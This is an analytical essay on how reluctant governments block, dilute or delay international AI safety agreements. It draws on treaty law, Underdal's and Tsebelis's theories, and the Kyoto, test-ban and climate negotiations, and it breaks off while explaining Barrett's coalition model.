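# How reluctant states limit the pace of international AI safety standards and coordination

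## How an international agreement is made and where one state can stop it

An AI safety standard is a shared rule or method for testing, limiting or reporting on artificial intelligence systems. A few legally bind governments, but most are voluntary, and most reach only part of the world. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding". It cites a 2024 United Nations count in which only seven states, the wealthy industrial countries of the G7, belonged to all seven leading initiatives, while a hundred others belonged to none.

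A state takes on an international duty by agreeing to it, and no world legislature can impose one by majority vote. Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty on how states make treaties, sets out the basic rule that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. The United States signed the convention in 1970 and never ratified it, but it accepts much of the text as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states.

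Private companies hold much of the practical power over AI. Chesterman points out that a small number of them decide which frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. But a company cannot commit a country to an international agreement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows the diplomatic debates on AI up to mid-2025 and concludes that states still play the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating, and carrying out agreements.

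### What a reluctant state can do

A government that dislikes a proposed agreement has five courses open to it, and it can combine them.

- It can block, using a voting rule or its own weight to stop the decision altogether.
- It can dilute, letting a text go ahead after bargaining its content down.
- It can delay, which means talking on without refusing while nothing changes outside the room.
- It can stay outside and let the others conclude the agreement. Such a state is a holdout. If it also enjoys the benefit of the others' restraint without sharing the cost, it is a free rider.
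- It can leave later, once the duties begin to cost something.

*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a small example of how such agreements are made. In September 2024 governments promised to create a UN scientific panel on AI and a yearly policy dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiation, and the General Assembly approved both bodies by consensus in August 2025. The text left out military uses, and Caroli and Mande call the result a "minimum common denominator". They do not attribute the cuts to any one government, so their account is evidence that many governments, rather than a single great power, weakened the text. The United States let the resolution pass, but a month later its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council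 that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

The dialogue first met in July 2026, twenty-two months after it was promised. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times during those twenty-two months. Delay is therefore a more effective tactic in this field than in most.

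### From agenda to text

An agreement begins when an international body agrees to discuss the subject. A reluctant state can argue that the subject belongs elsewhere, and governments do often prefer to handle military AI in separate security forums, such as the long-running talks on autonomous weapons. A state can also open its own venue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a few weeks in mid-2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, while the United States and 34 other governments issued a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Having more venues makes it easier for a government to pick the one that requires the least of it.

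An agenda can also shift away from safety without a great power pushing for it. The organisers of the UN dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it met. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The next stage is the mandate, which sets what the negotiators may produce and by when. A state that does not want a treaty can agree to talks on the condition that they do not become treaty negotiations. The UN dialogue is a platform for discussion, and Tanner and colleagues report that its present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel has a three-year term, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence.

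States weaken an agreement mostly while drafting it. Negotiators can reduce a duty to test frontier models to a promise to encourage testing, define "frontier" so narrowly that no existing system qualifies, or add a national security exception that exempts the most dangerous uses. A state may win all of these concessions and still not join. The Vienna Convention distinguishes between a negotiating state, which helped to write and adopt the text, a contracting state, which has consented to be bound, and a party, for which the treaty is in force. A negotiating state has no obligation to become a contracting state or a party.

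### The rules for adopting a text

Adoption fixes the wording of a treaty. It binds nobody to the substance yet. Three decision rules are common.

Under consensus, a meeting adopts a text only if no state present formally objects. This demands less than a unanimous vote in favour, because a government can stay silent and let through a text it has no intention of following. It also means that any state present, whatever its size, can block the text. A simple majority needs more than half of the votes cast, and a two-thirds majority needs at least twice as many votes for as against. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, requires two-thirds for what the UN Charter calls important questions and a simple majority for the rest, although it often adopts texts without a vote. Its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations.

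Article 9 of the Vienna Convention normally requires all the states that helped draft a treaty to consent before its text is adopted. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Article 5 preserves any rules an international organisation has of its own. So a treaty conference that works by consensus does so because its participants chose or inherited that rule, when they could have voted instead.

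A state can have a veto, the power to stop a decision alone, either because a rule grants it or because the agreement would not work without that state. Replacing consensus with a two-thirds vote removes only the first kind of veto. An outvoted state that the agreement needs can still stop it by refusing to ratify.

The UN Security Council is a special case because the law gives five of its fifteen members a veto. A decision of substance needs nine votes in favour and none against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. This veto matters because the Council can impose duties on every UN member without asking each for consent, which almost nothing else in international law can do. A veto blocks the Council's decision, but other states can still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, and no such formal veto applies in the General Assembly, at a treaty conference or in a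 standards committee.

### From text to binding duty

After a treaty is adopted, each government decides separately whether to join. Signing usually expresses only a willingness to continue the process, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it considers whether to ratify. This duty ends when the state makes clear that it will not become a party.

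Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval between signature and ratification gives states time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state can also let that time pass without acting. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep the country out even when the president and most of the Senate want to join.

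A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions as they apply to that state. If a country exempts its military laboratories from inspection, a party that accepts the reservation may keep its own military laboratories closed to that country. The provision still applies in full among the other parties. Negotiators can forbid reservations in the treaty text, and even if they do not, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Forbidding reservations protects the treaty's content but gives a doubtful state another reason not to join.

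Entry into force is the moment a treaty becomes binding. If the text contains no rule on this, all the negotiating states must first consent, which gives each of them a veto. Drafters therefore usually specify how many states must ratify, and sometimes which ones. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's own members, so no single reluctant state can hold it up. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty must be ratified by all 44 states it lists, and has never entered into force. A low threshold lets a treaty take effect early, but possibly without the countries whose conduct prompted it. A demanding one protects states from being bound before their rivals are, but gives every listed state a veto.

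Even uncontroversial treaties are slow to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 ratifications, which took from May 1969 to January 1980. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

Rules about AI would also need frequent revision because the technology changes fast. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that rejects it, so a reluctant state could refuse each update and keep the old terms. One remedy is a framework treaty that sets general aims, followed by protocols that set specific duties. According to the United Nations' guide, this method makes the process simpler and faster, especially in environmental law. Optional protocols let some parties accept stricter duties among themselves, which the guide calls a "two-tier system".

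Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they cannot use their domestic law as an excuse. But the general law of treaties does not provide for inspectors. If the drafters left verification out of the text, perhaps because one state objected, a party can report little and comply loosely for years. If a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of every other party, Article 60 lets each of the others suspend the treaty for itself. A limit on training frontier models would plausibly be a treaty of this type, so a serious breach by one large state could let all the others suspend their obligations.

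A state normally withdraws from a treaty under the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The treaty usually stays in force after a state leaves. But a state whose membership the others value can win much of what it could have won by objecting at the start if it threatens to leave.

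### Four kinds of standard

Only treaty obligations go through every step of this sequence. States negotiate treaties at diplomatic conferences or in organisations such as the UN and the Council of Europe.

A political declaration does not go through ratification or entry into force. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no binding obligation. The UN General Assembly, the G7, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and the AI summits all produce such texts, and a government can decline to sign with little consequence, as the United States did at the Paris summit of February 2025. Support can also fade without any refusal. In May 2026 the G7 countries updated their voluntary reporting framework for AI, but Tanner and colleagues note that the texts from the leaders' summit a month later did not mention the process behind it. Declarations do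 sometimes gain legal force over time, as parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights did when they became binding as customary international law.

Technical standards specify methods, such as how to measure a model's error rate or manage risk inside a company. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission write many of them through a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, some of which are private. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it, so one country cannot block it alone. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, works on benchmarks for AI.

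The fourth kind, shared testing practice, is how government institutes and AI developers examine a model before release. After the first AI summit in 2023, several countries set up safety institutes for this work. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No foreign government has to approve such an agreement, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 offers developers a voluntary scheme for early government access and rules out mandatory licensing. The United Nations panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions, and it reported that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves.

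### Why some refusals matter more than others

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, but two countries hold most of the computing power (often called compute), the chips and processing needed to train and run AI systems. According to the United Nations panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China 15%, and all other countries together 10%. A treaty normally applies to the territory of its parties, so an agreement joined by every country except the United States and China would cover about a tenth of this capacity. If China also joined, it would cover a quarter.

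These shares are uncertain. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same 75% and 15% in a dataset that runs to March 2025 and covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think the distribution is broadly representative but warn that national shares could change dramatically. They also note that customers abroad can rent these machines through cloud services, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

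Other measures rank the indispensable states differently. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. By this count, China's share is about a third, not 15%. At some steps of the supply chain, a single company has 80% or more of the world market. ASML of the Netherlands has such a share in the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC of Taiwan has one in making leading-edge chips. A government with little computing power of its own may therefore still be hard to leave out of an agreement.

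There are four competing views on what should follow. The first is that an agreement can move only as fast as the least willing state whose participation it needs. The second is that willing states should form a coalition, bind themselves now and bring in the others later. The third is that the United States and China should settle the main points between themselves before anyone drafts a global text. The fourth, held by the reluctant governments, is that holding back is good policy because early global rules would burden a useful technology and strengthen institutions they do not trust.

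## The view that the least willing necessary state sets the pace

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, published the theory behind this view in a 1980 book about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. He argued that when governments can manage a shared problem only if every significant party agrees, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious programme. Applied to AI, it suggests that negotiators should find out what the most reluctant government whose agreement they need will sign, settle for that, and try to tighten it later.

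### Underdal's law and its conditions

Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace the law to three assumptions: an international decision needs the consent of every state it covers, governments judge a proposal by the consequences they expect from it, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Under these assumptions, the state that wants least determines how strict the agreement is. It rejects anything stricter than its own limit because it would rather have no agreement, and the more willing states accept the weaker version because they prefer it to none.

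Underdal attached a further condition, that the parties consider the measure "only on its own merits", which means that no party trades its consent for a concession on another issue. He accepted that arguments, payments and political pressure can shift a reluctant party. But supporters of a new rule have to win over every opponent, because any one of them can block it by doing nothing.

In 1998 he narrowed the claim. A state that refuses to join may be unable to stop the others from going ahead, so only a pivotal party, one the agreement cannot do without, has a veto in practice. The more careful view is therefore about the least willing *necessary* state. A small country with no AI industry cannot slow the others by objecting to a draft unless a consensus rule gives it that power.

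### Five states and one target

Suppose five states of equal size negotiate a uniform cut in some harmful activity. The most they would accept is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units respectively. If all five must join, they settle at 10 each, for a total cut of 50. If the three most willing go ahead alone, they settle at 30 each, for a total cut of 90.

| Members | Cut by each member | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
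| All five | 10 | 50 |
| The four most willing | 20 | 80 |
| The three most willing | 30 | 90 |
| The two most willing | 40 | 80 |
| The most willing alone | 50 | 50 |

Depth (how much each member does) trades off against breadth (how many members there are). The total contribution is highest with three members. A fourth would contribute 20 units but reduce the other three members' contributions by 10 each, for a net loss of 10.

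If each of the five states did the most it would accept, the total would be 150, three times what the uniform agreement yields.

The example also assumes that outsiders do nothing and that a state's limit stays the same no matter who else joins. A government that fears losing business to a country outside the agreement would probably lower its limit. Proposed trade clubs are meant to solve this problem.

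The comparison also depends on the states' relative sizes. If the least willing of the five states emits six times as much as each of the others, a 10% cut by all five removes more than a 30% cut by the three most willing. The two options remove the same amount when the reluctant state emits five times as much as each of the others. The case for accepting a reluctant state's terms therefore grows stronger as its share of the activity increases.

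### Veto players

George Tsebelis, a political scientist who compares national political systems, developed a related theory. He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The win set contains the changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If all five states in the example must agree, the win set contains every uniform cut above zero and up to 10.

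Adding a veto player can shrink the win set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. A sixth state with a limit of 25 would not change the range the five could agree on, while a sixth with a limit of 5 would halve it. The number of governments therefore matters less than how far apart their positions are. The player who writes the proposal also has an advantage, because it can pick the point in the win set it prefers. An ambitious drafter would propose 10, and a reluctant one might propose 3.

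Hovi and Sprinz stress that the two theories make different predictions. Underdal expects governments to adopt the weakest programme. Tsebelis expects the existing arrangement to be hard to change, whether it is weak or strong. His theory also covers cases where governments disagree about several things at once, whereas Underdal's applies only when they disagree along a single scale from less to more ambitious.

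### Kyoto's threshold

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 illustrates the two ways a state can hold a veto over an agreement: the rules may require its consent, or the agreement may not work in practice without it. An agreement may depend on a state because that state accounts for much of the activity being regulated, or because other states will not accept costs that a rival avoids.

The Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Under Article 25, it could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including developed countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

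No single country had a veto under this clause at the start. The United States produced about 36% of the group's emissions, so the others could still reach 64% without it. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Russia produced about 17%, so without both countries the rest could reach only about 47%. UNFCCC's *Russian decision on ratification* (2004) states that with the United States out, only Russia's participation could meet the threshold. By April 2004, 84 parties had ratified, more than the 55 required, but they represented only 44.2% of the relevant emissions, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Kyoto Protocol*.

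One departure had thus created a veto that the text did not contain. In general, when a threshold is based on shares, each large state that leaves lets the next one demand more in return for taking part.

The United States, meanwhile, was not legally necessary. Hovi and Sprinz cite Kyoto's entry into force as evidence that even a superpower is not always pivotal. The example shows that the treaty could take effect without the United States, but it is less convincing when applied to the climate, because the United States was the largest emitter in the group and took on no target, so the protocol could not limit its emissions.

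### What Russia gained by waiting

Russia had already negotiated a generous target. It promised only to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had reduced them by an estimated 30% over the following decade. It could comply without doing anything and sell its unused allowances to other countries. Henry and Sundstrom (2007) therefore ask in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* why Russia took so long to ratify the treaty.

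Part of the answer is what Russia gained during the negotiations. The Kyoto Protocol let countries count carbon absorbed by managed forests towards their targets, up to a limit. Governments agreed on the limits in Bonn in July 2001, but at the follow-up talks in Marrakesh that November, Russia threatened to block the whole outcome unless it got more, as edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks* reported at the time. The Marrakesh decision, UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), lists a limit of 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year for Russia, but a footnote raises this to 33 million. The next largest limit was Japan's, at 13 million. Over the five years of the first target period, the change let Russia count up to 77 million more tonnes of carbon, or about 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

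Lyman, who covered the Marrakesh talks for the news service BNA, quoted a World Wildlife Fund campaigner who said Japan and Russia had so much bargaining power because the treaty "would almost surely be dead" without them.

Russia had more to gain in trade. It wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the support of the European Union, which was demanding that Russia raise its low domestic gas prices. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, described the Kyoto Protocol as valuable leverage for Russia in these talks. The following month the EU agreed to support Russia's membership, and President Vladimir Putin said that the EU's willingness to accommodate Russia would affect Russia's attitude to Kyoto "in a positive way". Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) described his words as apparent confirmation that Kyoto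 had been a bargaining chip. Russia's parliament ratified the protocol that autumn, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005.

Neither side formally acknowledged a trade, and Putin denied that there was a formal bargain, but the circumstantial evidence for a trade is fairly strong. A few days before the May summit, Russia's envoy to the EU said publicly that ratification depended on satisfying Russian interests in other areas, and he named the WTO. Alexander Golub, an economist at the American group Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand on gas prices. Douma thinks Russia's hostility to the protocol was probably a tactic for winning concessions, and cites an explanation to that effect that EU commissioner Günter Verheugen gave to the German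 parliament.

Besides bargaining, economic and scientific doubts contributed to the delay. Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that the protocol would stifle Russian growth, and the country's best-known climatologist doubted that human emissions were driving the warming. Most Russian economists disagreed with Illarionov, but Henry and Sundstrom think Putin wanted to be sure. They also think his wish to look like a good partner to Europe mattered. Their evidence comes partly from fourteen interviews, several with people who had campaigned for ratification, and they concede that decisions inside the Kremlin remain somewhat opaque.

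Russia also had setbacks. The American exit gave it leverage but removed the biggest likely buyer of its spare allowances. In 2001, estimates of Russia's possible income from selling them ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. By 2004, one consultancy put the range at $150 million to $2 billion. Russia also did not gain admission to the WTO until 2012.

Underdal's law does not fit this case well, because Russia mainly traded its consent for something outside the treaty, which Underdal's condition about "its own merits" rules out. Russia did not force the other countries' targets down, although the extra forest credits loosened its own. It had more influence over the date than over the content. The protocol entered into force seven years and two months after it was adopted. An AI treaty adopted in late 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2, and delayed for as long would enter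 into force about now.

### The test ban treaty's list

Under Kyoto's formula, if one large emitter stayed out, a combination of others could still make up the required share. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on its list ratify it. Those states all had nuclear power or research reactors when governments drew up the list.

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty could not enter into force until every state on a specified list had ratified it, and India was on the list. More than 170 countries have ratified, but India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed without ratifying,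 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The drafters made the list because a nuclear-armed state gains little from a test ban that leaves its rivals free to test. But the list includes states that do not intend to join, and Russia could not have been won over with concessions, as it was over Kyoto, while eight other governments were also holding out.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some value. North Korea is the only state known to have carried out nuclear test explosions between 1999 and 2023, and the monitoring network that governments built for the treaty makes a secret test hard to hide. The treaty's influence is difficult to separate from other causes, since the main nuclear powers had already tested extensively and could use computer simulations. Still, the record suggests that a treaty can influence what states do even when a few reluctant ones keep it from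 taking legal force.

### Ways round the least willing state

A government that wants an ambitious agreement can pay a reluctant one, ask less of it, or let it exempt itself. Hovi and Sprinz mention payments only in passing, but one of their cases shows that they can work indirectly. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations under a unanimity rule, and the United Kingdom was the least willing member. The other governments compensated Britain's allies, who then dropped their opposition. Britain still had a veto, but once it stood alone it decided that using the veto was not worth the isolation and gave way.

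In the five-state example, moving every state from 10 to 20 units of cuts would add 50 units in total. Only the least willing state would go beyond its limit, by 10 units, so the other four could afford to pay it quite well. They might choose not to, because payment rewards reluctance, and governments that see it working may start to exaggerate their own.

Kyoto used differentiated duties, meaning different requirements for different states. The EU, Switzerland and most central and eastern European countries had to cut their emissions by 8%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. Russia had to hold its emissions steady, Iceland could increase its emissions by 10%, and developing countries had no targets. Differentiated duties let willing states commit to more than the least willing state would accept, but they also invite complaints about fairness. Illarionov objected that Russia would have obligations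 while China, which emitted about twice as much, had none.

An opt-out lets a body adopt a strict rule while allowing an unwilling member to exempt itself. At the International Whaling Commission, a three-quarters majority can change the rules on catches, but the change does not bind a member that objects in time. The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, but Norway, one of the countries whose compliance mattered, objected and still hunts whales.

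Hovi and Sprinz put more weight on the many bodies that do not require unanimity. They reproduce figures from a database of environmental regimes compiled by Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn. The formal rule was unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but in practice governments used one or the other in 79%. Qualified majorities, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, were the formal rule in 22% of cases but were used in only 8%. The figures support Hovi and Sprinz's point that the law does not hold everywhere, but they also suggest that governments often decline to outvote one another even when the rules allow it.

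The Kyoto Protocol contains a version of this restraint. Under Article 20, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment if all efforts to reach consensus fail. But Article 21 forbids any change to the list of national targets without the written consent of the country concerned, so the other parties could not outvote a country on how much it had to cut.

The order of votes can also affect the outcome. Two states might both prefer either a strict or a mild proposal to no agreement, while one favors the strict text and the other the mild one. If the chair puts the strict text first, the state that favors the mild text can reject it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild text as better than nothing. If the chair puts the mild text first, the same reasoning leads to the strict one. The model is simple and assumes that neither state can credibly threaten to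 walk out, but it explains why diplomats fight over agendas that look purely procedural.

### When the veto protects the ambitious

Underdal assumed that if talks fail, each state goes back to deciding for itself. That fits negotiations over a new treaty, but in an established organisation the old rules usually stay in place, so a veto preserves them.

Hovi and Sprinz give the example of UN sanctions on Iraq. In 1990 any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions. Once the Council had imposed them, lifting them required a new decision, which any permanent member could also veto. The outcome then depended on the state most determined to keep the sanctions rather than the one most reluctant to impose them. Something similar happened in the European Union in 1996 and 1997, when Britain proposed to limit the liability of governments that break European law. The proposal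 failed because a treaty change needed unanimity.

In an AI agreement, a reluctant government would find it hard to repeal a strict rule that others wanted to keep, but a weak first text would be just as hard to strengthen. Accepting a modest agreement now and improving it later works only if the reluctant state eventually wants the improvement or the agreement can be amended without its consent.

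### Consensus in the climate talks

The UN climate talks run on consensus largely because governments never agreed on how to vote. The 1992 convention required them to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, but they were divided over a draft rule on voting. Oil exporters were among those who opposed majority decisions on substance. Since 1995 the conference has applied the other draft rules without that one. Any government that prefers consensus can block a voting rule, because adopting one would itself require consensus. The Kyoto Protocol inherited this arrangement through Article 13, which applies the convention's rules of procedure unless the parties decide otherwise by consensus.

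The position of the United States helped shape the design of the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to Wirth (2015), the United States announced before the conference that it would not accept legally binding emission cuts. The negotiators therefore made only the procedure binding. Every party must submit a national target, report on its progress, and submit a new target every five years, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to achieve it.

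Brunnée (2020), in *International Environmental Law and Climate*, finds it ironic that the Paris Agreement loosened some of the constraints sovereignty had placed on the climate talks by putting states' sovereignty over their own policies first. Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, thought the agreement's modest approach gave a firmer foundation than Kyoto's more ambitious one, but warned that it was far too early to call it a success.

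The design brought in members quickly. To enter into force, the agreement also needed 55 parties with 55% of emissions, this time counted worldwide. It took effect in November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. China and the United States had both joined by then, and nearly every country eventually did.

In the five-state example, the Paris approach lets each state offer its own number, which could in theory produce the full 150. In practice, a government can offer less than it would have accepted in a binding deal, because its offer no longer secures anyone else's. Emissions have continued to rise. In *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, Vasilopoulos cites a warning from the UN's environment agency that the world is heading for 2.8°C of warming, well above the agreement's upper limit of 2°C. That is a poor result, although nobody can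 know what would have happened under a stricter treaty with fewer members, or under no treaty. The light obligations also failed to keep every state in the agreement, as President Donald Trump began withdrawing the United States for a second time in 2025.

### COP31

Türkiye hosted the thirty-first yearly climate conference, known as the COP, in Antalya in November 2026, and Australia led the negotiations. The two governments proposed an overall political statement, the Antalya Pact, but failed to get it approved despite almost 50 hours of overtime. This was the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009.

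The dispute was over whether to repeat the commitment governments made in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. Vasilopoulos names Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia as the main opponents of any explicit reference to phasing them out. The Saudi negotiator argued that Arab countries had caused less than 2% of historical emissions and that the rich industrialised nations should carry the main responsibility. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels.

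Up to this point, Underdal's law describes events well. The chairs were looking for wording that nobody would block, and the least willing countries determined what the text left out. But then more willing countries blocked it. According to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and without consensus the text had no standing. The United Kingdom, Norway, Belize and Vanuatu also rejected it. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* summarises the EU's joint declaration, which said that reaching consensus was not in itself a reason to accept a weak result.

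This is much closer to Tsebelis than to Underdal. 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement* points out that the failure in Antalya did not cancel the existing commitment from Dubai. For the EU, a new text that omitted fossil fuels could be worse than no new text. The ambitious governments used consensus to defend what they had, much as other EU members had used unanimity against Britain. They got nothing stronger, and they lost the rest of the pact, which included calls for faster action on methane, forests and climate adaptation.

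Countries at Antalya, though, could be willing on one issue and reluctant on another. The EU was among the reluctant on money. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, noted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) that developed countries, including the EU, had resisted making a programme on climate finance a formal agenda item. Some critics called the EU's stand on fossil fuels a smokescreen for avoiding commitments to pay. With two issues under negotiation, we cannot rank countries on a single scale from least to most ambitious, and Underdal's law gives no basis for deciding whose programme should win.

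The failure was also only partial. The conference adopted decisions on climate finance and on helping workers and communities through the energy transition, but a separate decision on cutting emissions failed after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to the same think tank. Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes* reports that more than 90 countries signed a voluntary pledge on electrification. The United States took no part for the second year running. It therefore could not block anything, but any text the others agreed on would have lacked the support of one of the world's largest emitters.

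### Which states are necessary for AI

The London think tank Chatham House warns that the UN's reliance on consensus may reduce agreements on AI to the lowest common denominator. However, it attributes the lack of progress mainly to the positions of the two leading AI powers. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained system) or training processes.

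China and the United States object to different things, so identifying the less willing country explains only part of the difficulty. Removing the inspections might satisfy China but would leave the limits that the United States dislikes. If the limits were softened instead, the United States might be satisfied, but any serious check on them would still trouble China. There may be fewer agreements that both would prefer to the present situation than either government's objections alone would suggest. Chatham House's description could also go out of date, since a government can change its position more easily than its share of the world's chips.

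Kyoto's threshold for entry into force gives a rough idea of how a treaty on computing power would work. By the United Nations panel's figures, the United States has 75% of capacity and China has 15%, so a 55% threshold would give the United States a veto from the start. To avoid this, drafters would have to set the threshold no higher than 25%. But if the United States then stayed out, any threshold above 10% would let China demand concessions in return for ratifying, as Russia could in 2004.

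Which states are necessary depends on what the rule is for. A common format for reporting AI accidents would be useful even if a large country ignored it, but a cap on the training of frontier models would achieve little without the country that has most of the chips, even if the treaty needed few ratifications to take effect. Hovi and Sprinz make the general point that what counts as pivotal varies with the context. For AI, the least willing necessary state may therefore differ for each kind of standard, and some modest standards may not have one.

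Chatham House expects that a lasting system may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. Tsebelis's theory offers a possible reason. A crisis makes the status quo worse for the governments that hold vetoes, so they would prefer a wider range of changes to it, even if they are no more public-spirited than before.

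## The view that willing states should go ahead without the others

Governments that want strict AI rules can act before the reluctant ones change their minds. They can write an agreement among themselves, bring it into force and leave it open for others to join. Supporters of this approach accept that outsiders can do harm, but argue that once an agreement exists, outsiders must join it, adapt to it or accept the disadvantages of differing from it.

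### The case for moving first

A government that starts regulating a subject late often finds it easier to copy a working rule than to invent one. Firms under strong regulation may also lobby for similar rules abroad because they want a level playing field, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The first states to apply a rule also discover what it costs and where it fails, and others can learn this without trying the rule themselves.

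Going ahead also weakens a holdout's bargaining position. Russia could demand major concessions for ratifying Kyoto because the treaty could not have taken effect without it. Governments that already have an agreement have less reason to make such concessions. This is partly why Trager and colleagues recommend starting with a small group while wider talks continue. The small agreement is a fallback if those talks fail, and it may make a broad agreement easier to reach.

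The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has some experience of going ahead without other states. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, names its conventions on cybercrime and data protection as treaties that gained support beyond Europe. The cybercrime convention of 2001 now has around eighty parties, including the United States and Japan. But Russia and China never joined, and Russia instead proposed a rival convention at the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. A large state that objects to one treaty may therefore be able to get a rival treaty adopted.

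### Barrett's ten states

The economist Scott Barrett put the main objection into a simple model in the 1990s and developed it in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to restrain some harmful activity. A state that does so loses 3.5 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5, so none acts. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, for a combined net gain of 65.

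No authority can force the states to keep a promise, so an agreement lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A group of four meets both conditions. Each member receives 4 and gives up 3.5, so it is 0.5 better off. If one left, the other three would each receive 3 and give up 3.5, so they would leave too, and the state that left first would end up with nothing.

A fifth state has no such worry, and it would gain only 1.5 by joining (5 received minus 3.5 given up), compared with 4 by staying out. It therefore stays out, as do the other five. The four members gain 2 in total and the six free riders gain 24, so each free rider gains eight times as much as each member. The combined gain of 26 is well short of the 65 that the ten states would gain if they all joined.

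The size of the stable group depends on what restraint costs:

| Cost of restraint to each state | Members of the stable group | Total gain | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

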